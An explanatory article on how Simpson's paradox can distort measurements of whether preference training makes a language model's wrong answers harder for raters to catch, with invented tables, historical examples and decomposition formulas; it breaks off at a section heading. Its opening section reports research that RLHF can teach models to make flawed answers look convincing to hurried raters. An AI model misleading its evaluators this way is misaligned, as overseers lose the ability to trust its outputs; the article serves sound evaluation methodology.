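# Simpson's paradox in rater approval of wrong answers before and after preference training

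## What is measured when raters approve wrong answers?

In Simpson's paradox, a percentage can be higher in one group than in another overall, yet lower in that same group within every subgroup of cases. This could affect studies of whether training a language model on human approval makes its mistakes harder to spot. Researchers compare how often people accept the model's wrong answers before and after that training. But the model gets different questions wrong after training, so the two percentages describe different sets of answers.

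### Preference training and the raters

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers then usually give it preference training, which trains it further to produce answers that people, or a model of people's judgements, rate highly. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People first judge many answers, often by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to imitate those judgements, because paying people to judge every answer that training requires would cost too much. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model over many rounds so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

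Preference training need not check whether an answer is true. The reward model imitates human judgement, including its weaknesses. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) note in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* that hurried people overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive or long. Training can therefore raise the score either by improving answers or by making bad answers look better.

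To see how much of the latter has happened, researchers put the same questions to a copy of the model from before preference training and a copy from after. Raters, who do not know which copy wrote an answer, judge whether it is correct, usually under a time limit. Researchers also need a gold label for each answer, meaning a trusted verdict on whether it is correct, obtained independently of the raters. For questions about a long passage, Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes and took the gold label from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit. For computer programs, they gave raters ten minutes and took the gold label from unit tests, which are small automatic checks that run the program on a known input and compare the output with the expected one. There were about 34 tests per problem on average.

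A gold label is trusted but can be wrong, since a faulty program can pass 34 tests and fail a 35th. Researchers also have to define approval, including how to count a rater who is 50% sure of an answer and so has neither accepted nor rejected it. The study just mentioned counted only confidence above 50% as approval.

### The false-positive rate and its denominator

With gold labels and raters' verdicts both in hand, researchers can compute the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that raters approve as correct:

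$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that raters approve}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

The term "false positive" comes from diagnostic testing, where it means a healthy person whom the test flags as ill. Here the rater serves as the test, and a false positive is a wrong answer that the rater judges correct.

Two other figures usually appear beside this one and are easy to confuse with it. Overall approval is the share of all answers, right and wrong, that raters approve. The raters' error rate is the share of all answers on which raters disagree with the gold label, in either direction. The table below uses invented numbers to show all three for a model that answers the same 200 questions before and after preference training.

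| Invented example, 200 questions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 100 | 140 |
| Correct answers that raters approve | 70 | 98 |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 60 |
| Wrong answers that raters approve | 40 | 24 |
| Overall approval | 110 of 200 (55%) | 122 of 200 (61%) |
| Raters' error rate | 70 of 200 (35%) | 66 of 200 (33%) |
| False-positive rate | 40 of 100 (40%) | 24 of 60 (40%) |

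Overall approval rises by six points because there are 40 more correct answers after training. Raters approve 70% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones in both columns. Someone who saw only the overall figure might suspect that the model had learned to please raters without being correct more often.

The error rate misleads in a different way, because it counts both approvals of wrong answers and rejections of right ones. A rater who approves everything has a false-positive rate of 100% whatever the model does, but the rater's error rate equals the share of answers that are wrong, which in this example is 50% before training and 30% after. The rater would seem to have become much more careful while still approving everything.

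The false-positive rate comes closest to measuring whether wrong answers get past people, but its denominator depends on the model. The researchers choose the 200 questions, and the rate counts only those the model gets wrong. In the invented example, that is 100 questions before training and 60 after it. The 60 need not all be among the original 100. Suppose that training fixed 55 of the wrong answers and left 45 wrong, and that the trained model also fails on 15 questions it used to get right. Then the two rates have only 45 questions in common, while 55 count only in the "before" rate and 15 only in the "after" rate.

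The two sets of wrong answers will still differ even if researchers give both copies of the model the same questions and hide from the raters which copy wrote each answer, because the answers are sorted into right and wrong after both precautions are applied. A drug trial would have the same problem if it compared the severity of symptoms only among patients who fell ill, when the drug itself changed who fell ill.

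### The pooled rate as a weighted average

Comparing approval rates across different sets of wrong answers can mislead, because raters presumably find some wrong answers harder to catch than others. A rater can refute a wrong answer about a character's name by glancing at the passage, but may read carefully and still miss a wrong answer about the author's attitude.

To describe this, researchers can sort the questions into difficulty levels, groups of questions of similar difficulty which they fix before comparing the models. Each level has its own false-positive rate. The pooled rate is the false-positive rate over all wrong answers together, ignoring difficulty, and it is an average of the level-by-level rates. The weights in that average are the model's mix, the shares of its wrong answers that fall in each level. If $f_d$ is the false-positive rate in level $d$ and $w_d$ is the share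 of wrong answers in that level, the pooled rate $F$ is

$$F = \sum_d w_d f_d, \qquad \sum_d w_d = 1.$$

For any rate and any division into groups, the pooled rate is the average of the group rates, weighted by each group's share of the cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) derives this identity from the law of total probability. The pooled rate therefore never falls below the lowest group rate or rises above the highest, and its position between them depends on the groups' shares.

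Take the invented example again, and suppose now that 120 of the 200 questions are easy and 80 are hard.

| Invented example, wrong answers only | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: approved / wrong | 10 / 50 (20%) | 2 / 20 (10%) |
| Hard questions: approved / wrong | 30 / 50 (60%) | 22 / 40 (55%) |
| Pooled | 40 / 100 (40%) | 24 / 60 (40%) |

Before training, raters approve 20% of wrong answers on easy questions and 60% on hard ones. The wrong answers are split evenly between the two, so the pooled approval rate is 40%. After training, the approval rates fall to 10% and 55%, but two thirds of the wrong answers are now on hard questions, so the pooled rate is still 40% (1/3 × 10% + 2/3 × 55%). Raters catch a larger share of the errors on both easy and hard questions, but the pooled rate doesn't show this improvement because a larger share of the model's remaining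 errors are on the questions where raters miss the most.

With slightly different numbers, the pooled rate would have risen while the rate at both levels fell. This is called a reversal, and the next section gives the algebra behind it. There is also a much older, real example of a reversal.

### Kidney stones

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared ways of removing kidney stones, including open surgery, in which a surgeon exposes the kidney, and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation through a small cut in the skin. They counted a treatment as a success if, three months later, the stones were gone or measured less than 2 mm. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%) and the keyhole operation in 289 of 350 (83%). The keyhole operation looks better, and it also spares the patient major surgery.

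The picture changes when the patients are divided by the size of their stones. Dai and Wang (2025), in *Simpson's Paradox with Any Given Number of Factors*, give the counts:

| Successes / patients | Open surgery | Keyhole operation |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 / 87 (93%) | 234 / 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 / 263 (73%) | 55 / 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 / 350 (78%) | 289 / 350 (83%) |

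Open surgery had a higher success rate than the keyhole operation on both small and large kidney stones, but a lower success rate overall. *Confounding* (Bottou, 2018) explains that doctors tried to avoid open surgery, because of its risk of complications, except for patients with very large stones. As a result, about three quarters of the open-surgery patients had large stones, against fewer than a quarter of the keyhole patients. Large stones are harder to treat by either method, so they lowered the open-surgery average. Stone size affected success more than the choice of operation did, with open surgery succeeding on 73% of large stones and the keyhole operation on 87% of small ones.

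A language model's wrong answers can be compared to these patients, with the copies of the model from before and after training in place of the two operations and question difficulty in place of stone size. Doctors in the London hospitals chose which patients got which treatment, but nobody in a rater study assigns hard questions to the trained model. Its wrong answers shift toward hard questions because it answers more of the easy ones correctly (if that is what training does), and only wrong answers are counted.

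Even after the cases are divided, a further division could overturn the conclusion again. Bottou asks whether the availability of an experienced surgeon might have influenced both the choice of operation and its outcome. If it did, dividing the cases by that factor too could reverse the conclusion, but no one can now tell whether it did. Dai and Wang prove that, for any number of extra factors, one can construct data in which the conclusion reverses each time another factor enters the analysis. They do not estimate how often this happens, but its possibility is a reason to be careful about how one sorts questions by difficulty.

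### How the paradox got its name

The statisticians Karl Pearson, in 1899, and George Udny Yule, in 1903, noticed that combining groups can distort a comparison. In the version now named after Yule, two things are unrelated within every group but related when the groups are combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of sleeping in one's clothes and waking with a headache, which are related in the whole population but not among people who drank the same amount the night before. In a rater study, Yule's version would occur if the pooled approval rate changed while the rate at every difficulty level stayed the same. Ernest Nagel and Morris Cohen published an example of a full reversal in 1934, as an exercise for logic students.

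Colin Blyth introduced the name "Simpson's paradox" in 1972, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. In Simpson's own example, the treatment's advantage disappears in the total but does not reverse. Among men, 8 of 13 treated patients recover (62%), against 4 of 7 untreated (57%). Among women, 12 of 27 treated patients recover (44%), against 2 of 5 untreated (40%). Overall, 20 of 40 treated patients and 6 of 12 untreated patients recover, which is 50% each. As in the invented example above, this happens because most of the treated patients are women, who recover less often with or without the treatment.

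Simpson's paradox also appeared early in the Covid-19 pandemic. A larger share of people with known cases died in Italy than in China, but within every age group the share was larger in China.

Suppose a rater study reports a higher pooled false-positive rate after preference training. The training may have made wrong answers more convincing, so that raters now approve mistakes they would have caught before. Or it may have removed mistakes on easy questions, which raters used to catch, and left those on hard questions, which a rater with three minutes would often miss whether the model made them before or after training. In that case, the pooled rate would rise even if raters were as good as before at catching errors at every level of difficulty.

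## How can the pooled rate rise while it falls at every difficulty level, or the reverse?

Suppose preference training fixes most of a model's mistakes on easy questions and none on hard ones. In invented example A, the model answers 500 easy and 500 hard questions, once before training and once after, and one rater judges each answer.

| Invented example A | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
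| Wrong answers on easy questions | 300 of 500 | 60 of 500 |
| Wrong answers on hard questions | 300 of 500 | 300 of 500 |
| Easy: approved / wrong | 60 / 300 (20%) | 9 / 60 (15%) |
| Hard: approved / wrong | 180 / 300 (60%) | 165 / 300 (55%) |
| Pooled | 240 / 600 (40%) | 174 / 360 (48.3%) |

The trained model is right 64% of the time, up from 40%. Raters' approval rate for its wrong answers falls by 5 percentage points on both easy and hard questions, but the pooled rate rises by 8.3 points.

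Before training, half of the wrong answers are on hard questions, so the pooled rate is halfway between 20% and 60%, at 40%. After training, 300 of the 360 wrong answers are on hard questions, so the pooled rate is five sixths of the way from 15% to 55%, at about 48%. The pooled rate rises because the larger share of wrong answers on hard questions outweighs the 5-point drop at each difficulty level. A researcher who saw only the pooled rates would probably report that training had made the model's mistakes more convincing, when they had become less convincing on both easy and hard questions.

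### A real deterioration that looks like an improvement

The pooled rate can also fall while raters become worse at catching mistakes at both difficulty levels, as in invented example B.

| Invented example B | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers on easy questions | 100 of 500 | 240 of 500 |
| Wrong answers on hard questions | 400 of 500 | 240 of 500 |
| Easy: approved / wrong | 20 / 100 (20%) | 60 / 240 (25%) |
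| Hard: approved / wrong | 240 / 400 (60%) | 156 / 240 (65%) |
| Pooled | 260 / 500 (52%) | 216 / 480 (45%) |

In example B, the model's accuracy barely changes, from 50% to 52%, but the mix of questions it gets wrong changes a lot. The model gets much worse at easy questions (80% right before training, 52% after) and much better at hard ones (20% before, 52% after), so the gains and losses nearly cancel. Hard questions account for 80% of the wrong answers before training and 50% after, so the two pooled rates are not comparable even though accuracy is similar.

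A swap that large would be unusual in practice, and example B uses one only to make the effect easy to see. Much smaller swaps can produce the same effect when the change in raters' behaviour is also small, as the next calculation shows.

### Splitting the change into a rate effect and a mix effect

The same problem arises in demography. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than a younger country even if its death rate is lower at every age. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference between two such overall rates into a part due to the rates at each age and a part due to the composition of the populations. *Oaxaca-Blinder Meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2023) sets out her formulas, which apply directly to false-positive rates.

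As before, $f_d$ is the false-positive rate in level $d$ and $w_d$ is that level's share of the wrong answers. Plain letters now stand for the model before training, and letters with a prime for the model after it. The change in the pooled rate is

$$F' - F = \sum_d \left( w'_d f'_d - w_d f_d \right).$$

Each term in the sum is a change in a product, and a change in a product splits into two pieces:

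$$w'f' - wf = (w' - w)\,\frac{f + f'}{2} + (f' - f)\,\frac{w + w'}{2}.$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the cross terms $w'f$ and $wf'$ each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Adding up over all the levels gives

$$F' - F = \underbrace{\sum_d (w'_d - w_d)\,\frac{f_d + f'_d}{2}}_{\text{mix effect}} \; + \; \underbrace{\sum_d (f'_d - f_d)\,\frac{w_d + w'_d}{2}}_{\text{rate effect}}.$$

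The mix effect is how much the pooled rate would change if only the shares had changed, with each level's false-positive rate held at the average of its before and after values. The rate effect is how much the pooled rate would change if only the false-positive rates had changed, with each level's share held at its average.

With two levels the mix effect becomes simpler. The two shares add up to one, so whatever the hard level gains, the easy level loses. Write $h$ for the hard share, and $\bar{g}$ for the approval gap, meaning the rate on hard questions minus the rate on easy ones, averaged over the two models. Then

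$$\text{mix effect} = (h' - h)\,\bar{g}.$$

In example A, the hard share rises by 33.3 points, from one half to five sixths, and the gap is 40 points both before and after. The mix effect is therefore a third of 40, or +13.3 points. The rate falls by 5 points at each level, so the rate effect is −5 points whatever the weights. The two effects add up to the observed rise of 8.3 points. In example B, the hard share falls by 30 points, so the mix effect is −12 points. Adding the rate effect of +5 points gives the observed fall of 7 points.

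When the rates at every level move the same way, the pooled rate moves the opposite way exactly when the mix effect has the opposite sign to the rate effect and is larger in size. If the hard and easy rates are 40 points apart, reversing a 5-point change in the rates takes a shift of more than 12.5 points in the hard share (5 divided by 40), and reversing a 1-point change takes a shift of more than 2.5 points.

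Example B also has a more ordinary version. Suppose again that the model gives 100 wrong answers on easy questions and 400 on hard ones before training, and that training raises raters' approval of wrong answers by 1 percentage point at each level. If the trained model makes 13 more mistakes on easy questions and 13 fewer on hard ones, its accuracy is unchanged, but the pooled rate falls slightly even though raters have become slightly worse at both levels. Finding 13 such changes in each direction among 1,000 answers would not be surprising. The smaller the real effect of training on raters, the smaller the change in the mix of easy and hard mistakes needed to hide it.

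#### The part that belongs to both effects

In examples A and B, the rate changes by the same amount at both difficulty levels. In the previous section's example, the rate fell by 10 points on easy questions and by 5 on hard ones, but the pooled rate stayed the same. Kitagawa's formula gives a mix effect of about +7.1 points and a rate effect of about −7.1, which cancel out.

Kitagawa also gave a three-part version. It calculates the effect of the change in mix at the old rates and the effect of the change in rates at the old mix, and the remainder is an interaction. In the same example, the mix contributes +6.7 points, the rates −7.5 and the interaction +0.8. The interaction is positive because the rate fell most on easy questions, which also became a smaller share of the mix. It cannot be attributed to the mix or the rates alone, and the two-part formula assigns half to each by convention.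 Other conventions would give somewhat different numbers, and a later section discusses the choice of weights.

#### A real case

The split works for any two groups. Linusson and Stamps (2018), in *Correlation and Simpson Conversion in 2×2×2 Contingency Tables*, give the votes in the US House of Representatives on the Civil Rights Act of 1964:

| Votes in favour / votes cast | Democrats | Republicans |
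|---|---|---|
| Northern states | 144 / 152 (95%) | 137 / 161 (85%) |
| Southern states | 8 / 91 (9%) | 0 / 11 (0%) |
| All states | 152 / 243 (63%) | 137 / 172 (80%) |

Democrats were more likely than Republicans to vote for the bill in both the North and the South, but less likely overall. Kitagawa's formula, with region in place of difficulty, splits the Republicans' overall lead of 17.1 points into a mix effect of +26.6 and a rate effect of −9.5. The mix effect is so large because region mattered far more than party. Support was about 86 points higher in the North than in the South, and 37% of the Democrats came from the South, compared with 6% of the Republicans.

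Researchers still use Kitagawa's formula. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021*, for example, applied it with levels defined by the mother's age and whether she was carrying more than one baby. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the formula requires only the rate and the share of cases at each level, not records of individual cases. So any reader can do the calculation if a rater study publishes the number of wrong answers and the approval rate at each difficulty level.

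The mix and rate effects can have opposite signs, so it makes little sense to report the percentage of the change that one of them "explains". In example A, the mix effect would explain 160% of the rise. The split also depends on how well the levels separate easy questions from hard ones, because if questions within a level still differ in difficulty, a shift among them counts toward the rate effect.

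### When a reversal cannot happen

Some pairs of models are safe from a reversal, and a researcher can often tell which from a few numbers.

If the mix of difficulty levels among wrong answers is the same before and after training, the pooled rate must rise when approval rises at every level and fall when it falls at every level. *Simpson's Paradox and Collapsibility* (2014) credits this explanation to Colin Blyth. With three or more levels, the mix can also change without affecting the pooled rate. If raters approve 20%, 40% and 60% of wrong answers on easy, medium and hard questions, a mix of one third each gives a pooled rate of 40%, and so does a mix of 10%, 80% and 10%. A change in the mix affects the pooled rate only if it moves wrong answers, on balance, towards levels with higher or lower approval.

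A reversal also requires approval rates to differ between easy and hard questions, both before and after training. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox: A Singularity of Statistical and Inductive Inference*, prove that with two levels no reversal can occur if either group has the same rate at both levels. For example, if raters approved 60% of wrong answers on both easy and hard questions before training, the pooled rate before training is 60% whatever the mix. If both rates are lower after training, any weighted average of them is also below 60%, so the pooled rate must fall too. The mix can still change the size of the pooled difference unless the two models' approval gaps between easy and hard questions average to zero.

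Finally, the pooled rate can move in the opposite direction from the rates at every level only if the range of those rates before training overlaps the range after training, because a pooled rate lies between the lowest and highest rates at the individual levels. If raters approve 60% of easy and 70% of hard wrong answers before training, and 20% and 35% after it, the pooled rate is at least 60% before training and at most 35% after, so no mix of difficulty levels can make it rise. In example A, the ranges are 20% to 60% and 15% to 55%, so they overlap between 20% and 55%.

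When the ranges overlap and the levels all move the same way, some mix of difficulty levels will always produce a reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this result to the statistician Yashaswini Mittal. In an extreme version of example A, nearly all the wrong answers before training are on easy questions and nearly all those after training are on hard ones, so the pooled rate rises from about 20% to about 55%.

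With two difficulty levels, the overlap condition has an equivalent form that is easier to check. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan (2024) show in *Resolution of Simpson's paradox via the common cause principle* that a reversal requires both rates at one level to lie below both rates at the other, so difficulty has to affect raters' approval more than training does. In example A, the easy rates of 20% and 15% are both below the hard rates of 60% and 55%. If training changed approval of wrong answers by 50 points and difficulty changed it by 20, a researcher could trust the direction of the pooled rate without checking the mix.

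The pooled rate can rise while the rates at both levels fall only if the trained model's wrong answers have shifted towards the level where raters approve them more often. If raters approve wrong answers more often on hard questions and the trained model's errors have shifted towards easy ones, the shift lowers the pooled rate, so any rise must come from higher approval at one level or both.

### Distortions that stop short of a reversal

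A pooled rate that moves in the right direction by the wrong amount is more common than a full reversal, and harder to notice because it doesn't look impossible. The following table changes only one thing in example A, the number of easy questions that the trained model still gets wrong. The approval rates after training stay at 15% and 55%, so the true improvement is always 5 points.

| Invented: easy questions still wrong after training | Hard share of wrong answers | Pooled rate after training | Change from 40% |
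|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 35% | −5 points |
| 240 | 55.6% | 37.2% | −2.8 points |
| 180 | 62.5% | 40% | 0 |
| 120 | 71.4% | 43.6% | +3.6 points |
| 60 | 83.3% | 48.3% | +8.3 points |

When training fixes 60 of the 300 easy mistakes, the pooled rate still falls, but by little more than half of the real improvement. When it fixes 120, the pooled rate does not change, and when it fixes more than 120, the pooled rate rises. A researcher who checks only for reversals would miss the distortion in the second row.

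Pooling can also exaggerate a real change. Take example A's mix, but suppose that raters have become worse and now approve 25% of wrong answers on easy questions and 65% on hard ones, an increase of 5 points at each level. The pooled rate after training is then 58.3%, a rise of 18.3 points. A researcher who relied on the pooled rate would correctly conclude that training made mistakes harder to catch, but would overestimate the effect more than threefold. This error is easy to miss because the pooled rate and the rates at each level all rise.

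I. J. Good and Yash Mittal gave the name "amalgamation paradox" to any case in which the pooled difference is larger than the difference in every group or smaller than the difference in every group. A reversal is an extreme form of it. The overlap condition prevents a reversal but not the milder forms. In the invented case where approval falls from 60% to 20% on easy questions and from 70% to 35% on hard ones, suppose that the wrong answers were split evenly between easy and hard questions before training and that 90% of them are on easy questions afterwards. The pooled rate falls from 65% to 21.5%, a drop of 43.5 points, which is larger than the drop of 40 points on easy questions and 35 on hard ones.

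The difficulty levels can also move in opposite directions. Training might make raters approve fewer wrong answers on easy questions and more on hard ones. No reversal is possible in that case because the levels share no direction to reverse, but the direction of the pooled rate still depends on the mix of difficulty levels, and the pooled rate alone cannot describe both changes. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay list the 27 combinations in which each of two levels and the total can rise, fall or stay the same, and prove that all of them are possible. Only four have both levels moving in the same direction while the total moves the opposite way or stays the same.

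An identical mix removes all of these distortions if the researcher reports differences in percentage points but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, not if the researcher reports odds ratios. The odds of approval are the number of approvals divided by the number of rejections, and an odds ratio compares the odds after training with the odds before. Logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no data such as raters' verdicts, estimates effects on this scale. Suppose that wrong answers are split evenly between easy and hard questions both before and after training, and that training doubles the odds of approval at each level, from 20% to 33.3% approval on easy questions and from 60% to 75% on hard ones. The pooled rate rises from 40% to 54.2%, which gives a pooled odds ratio of 1.77, although the ratio is exactly 2 at both levels. Odds ratios do not average the way percentages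 do, so a pooled odds ratio can differ from the ratios at each level even when the mix of questions is unchanged.

### Noise in small groups

Each difficulty level contains fewer answers than the whole set, and Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan mention in passing that this makes figures for subgroups less reliable than figures for the whole. If the counts in Example A came from a real study with one independent verdict per answer, the pooled rise of 8.3 points would have a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 3.3 points, and the researchers would call the rise statistically significant. Either of the 5-point falls could easily be due to chance, because the standard error would be 4.0 points for hard questions and 5.2 points for easy questions, where there are only 60 wrong answers after training.

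The researchers could not then claim to have found a reversal. They also could not claim that training had made raters worse, because the significant pooled result mostly measures the change in the mix. A reversal in a small sample may also disappear as more data come in. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay construct a sequence of growing data sets in which a reversal appears, vanishes, appears in the opposite direction and vanishes again, without end. The sequence is a mathematical curiosity, but it illustrates why nine approvals are weak grounds for declaring a reversal.

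### How often reversals arise

In 2009 the statisticians Pavlides and Perlman asked how likely a reversal is in a random table with two groups, two levels and two outcomes. In a rater study, the eight cells would hold the shares of wrong answers that raters approved or rejected, before and after training, on easy and hard questions. If every possible set of eight shares is equally likely, the probability of a reversal in one direction or the other is exactly 1 in 60. Petros Hadjicostas proved this result, and Linusson and Stamps also report it.

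How often reversals occur in random tables depends on how the tables are drawn. Pavlides and Perlman also tried the Jeffreys prior, a standard alternative that produces lopsided tables more often, and got about 2.67%. Hovhannisyan and Allahverdyan argue for a rule that makes lopsided tables more common still, chosen so that merging cells of a larger random table gives the same distribution as drawing the smaller table directly. They found reversals in about 4.29% of 10 million simulated tables. The largest of the three estimates is more than two and a half times the smallest.

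These figures offer limited reassurance because rater studies differ from random tables in ways that affect the result. Breaking down the 1-in-60 figure shows how. When all tables are equally likely, the four approval rates (easy and hard, before and after) are equally likely to fall in any of 24 orders. Only 4 of these allow a reversal, because both rates at one level must be below both rates at the other and the two levels must move in the same direction. The rates therefore rule out a reversal in five sixths of random tables, whatever the difficulty mix. In the remaining sixth, the mix produces a reversal in one table out of ten.

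Researchers sort questions by difficulty to create levels with very different approval rates. If the sorting works, and training changes approval by less than difficulty does, then whenever approval moves in the same direction at both levels, the rates are already in an order that allows a reversal. The starting point for the chance of a reversal is then closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 60. Even 1 in 10 is an average over random difficulty mixes, whereas training may push the mix steadily in one direction. It also averages over large and small changes in the rates, and small changes are much easier to reverse. So 1 in 10 isn't an estimate for rater studies, but 1 in 60 is no reason to ignore the problem.

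The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different doubt, that researchers can divide real data in many ways. A study might sort its questions by length, by subject, by the model's own accuracy or by how long raters took, and each new division is another chance to find a reversal. Dai and Wang show that any two unequal pooled rates can be divided into two groups that reverse the comparison. In their example, one treatment succeeds 80% of the time and the other 60%, but the first does worse in both groups, with 20% against 35% in one and 89% against 94% in the other. This happens because the group where success is rare contains only 13% of the first treatment's cases but 58% of the second's. Since such a division can be constructed for any unequal pooled rates, the mere possibility of a reversal is not evidence against a study. A critic needs a division with some reason behind it,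 preferably one that somebody chose before seeing the rates.

Reversals do sometimes occur in real comparisons over time. Downey (2021) reports in *In Search Of: Simpson's Paradox* that support for legal abortion fell at every level of education, at least under some conditions, while overall support rose. Over the same period, more people reached higher levels of education. The mix of education levels moved in one direction for years, for reasons separate from the change in support, so the chance of a reversal in a random table is a poor guide to how likely one is in such a population.

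## Do training and raters create the conditions for a reversal?

A reversal can happen only if training changes the mix of wrong answers and raters approve wrong answers more often at some difficulty levels than at others. The invented examples so far assumed both conditions. Researchers have gathered evidence on each, mostly while studying something else. The evidence suggests that the mix does change, but not always in the same direction.

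### Three routes to a different mix

Training may fix easy errors, as in example A, where the hard share of the wrong answers rose from one half to five sixths.

Training may also make right answers wrong. Before training, a model usually has more right answers on easy questions than on hard ones. If training spoils right answers more or less at random, most of the new errors will be on easy questions, and hard questions will make up a smaller share of the wrong answers.

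The remaining route is that training makes the model answer more often. Before preference training, a language model often rambles, repeats the question or drifts to another subject instead of giving a usable answer. After training it nearly always answers. Many of the new answers to easy questions will be right, but most of the new answers to hard questions will be wrong, so the share of wrong answers that come from hard questions rises even though the model has lost no knowledge. Invented example C has 100 easy and 100 hard questions.

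| Invented example C | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions: right / wrong / declined | 40 / 30 / 30 | 70 / 25 / 5 |
| Hard questions: right / wrong / declined | 10 / 40 / 50 | 20 / 75 / 5 |
| Hard share of wrong answers | 40 of 70 (57%) | 75 of 100 (75%) |
| Pooled rate, if raters approve 20% of easy and 60% of hard wrong answers | 30 of 70 (43%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

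The model's accuracy rises from 25% to 45%, but it gives 100 wrong answers instead of 70 because it declines 10 questions instead of 80. Raters catch errors as well as before, yet the pooled rate at which they approve wrong answers rises by 7 points, from 43% to 50%. If raters had improved by 5 points at both levels, the pooled rate would still have risen, to 45%, which would be a reversal.

Researchers also have to decide whether a declined question counts as a wrong answer. If they count it as one and raters never approve it, the pooled rate in example C goes from 30 of 150 (20%) before training to 50 of 110 (45%) after. The rise is now 25 points, again with no change in the raters.

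### Fewer refusals and more errors

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert et al., 2024) measured how often 32 models answer correctly, answer wrongly or avoid the question as questions get harder. The study tested ten GPT models from OpenAI, ten LLaMA models from Meta and twelve BLOOM models from BigScience. Seventeen were "raw" models, trained to predict text and little else. The other fifteen, which the study calls "shaped-up", had further training to follow instructions, in some cases with human feedback.

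Each model did five kinds of task: adding numbers, unscrambling anagrams, naming the largest city near a given one, answering science questions and reworking text or data. The researchers asked every question in 15 wordings and collected about 4.2 million answers, which they sorted with simple pattern-matching rules. They counted an answer as avoidant if the model declined or dodged the question, or produced nothing that could pass as an answer.

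Their difficulty scale runs from 0 to 100 and estimates the percentage of people who would fail a question. To build it, they asked people how hard they expected questions to be, then looked for a measurable feature that matched those expectations. The best match was the number of carries for sums, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the city is for questions about cities. Adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, while adding a 22-digit number to a 20-digit one scores 99. Because the scale is based on what people expect to be hard, it does not depend on how any of the models performed.

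Shaped-up models gave more right answers than raw ones, but also many more wrong ones, because avoidance shrank and in GPT-4 almost disappeared. Much of the avoidance in raw models was text that did not amount to an answer, and shaped-up models replaced it with plausible but wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues suggest that developers encouraged this by penalising answers that hedge.

Part of the change comes from size. The raw model GPT-3 ada has 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), whereas text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF, has 175 billion. To separate the effect of size from that of further training, the researchers compared nine pairs of raw and shaped-up models, each pair matched in size and initial training data. The shaped-up models again avoided answering much less often and gave wrong answers much more often.

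Only three of those nine pairs involve preference training. Meta trained the three LLaMA-2 chat models with RLHF, but BigScience trained the six shaped-up BLOOM models on a large collection of tasks, without human feedback. The shift from avoiding to guessing was also smaller in the LLaMA family than in the GPT family. So further training can replace avoidance with errors, but the size of that effect for preference training alone is uncertain.

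### Do the new errors fall on hard questions?

Training and raters create these conditions in example C, but the evidence from real models is mixed. In both raw and shaped-up models, wrong answers became more common as questions got harder, but avoidance mostly did not. If a raw model avoids easy and hard questions about equally often, and training then makes it answer all of them, more of its new answers will be wrong on hard questions than on easy ones. That would shift the mix of wrong answers towards hard questions.

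Other findings point the opposite way. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear gain on easy ones. A model that improves like this makes about as many easy errors but fewer hard ones, so hard questions account for a smaller share of its errors. Both models had already had RLHF, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training. No LLaMA model, including the largest chat version, got 60% of the easiest questions right after a discount for lucky guesses on the multiple-choice science questions. A trained model can therefore still make many errors on easy questions.

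The science questions are an exception. GPT-4 was almost perfect on them from the lowest difficulty to the middle of the range, so nearly all its wrong answers must have been on hard questions. Even for the same model, the wrong answers to science questions would have a very different mix of difficulties from the wrong answers to anagrams.

Zhou and colleagues plot the rates for each difficulty level but do not calculate what share of a model's wrong answers falls at each level. They published the answers and the difficulty scores, so anyone could calculate the shares for the three LLaMA-2 pairs.

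Pooling the models creates a smaller version of the same problem. LLaMA supplies seven of the 17 raw models but only three of the 15 shaped-up ones, so comparing the two groups' overall averages would partly compare model families. *SCIRIGOR* (2026), a set of test cases for automated scientific analysis, includes a case built on these data that avoids this problem by comparing raw with shaped-up models within each family and then weighting the three families equally. The case's reference answer matches the original finding that shaped-up models are right more often and also wrong more often.

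### Newer models

The 2024 study tested models that are now old, and it left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering. In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave similar tasks to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which do reason at length. o1-preview unscrambled the letters of "electroluminescence" but still turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy". On tasks from the hardest 1% of each kind, the o1 models often worked for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

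These hand-picked examples show only that such failures still occurred, not how common they were or whether the mix of wrong answers had changed. Developers can also reverse a fall in how often models decline to answer. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini makes many fewer errors than its o4-mini on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, because it declines to answer more often. Preference training that rewarded this kind of caution would reduce wrong answers on hard questions, if the model declined mainly the questions it was likely to get wrong.

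### Right answers that training breaks

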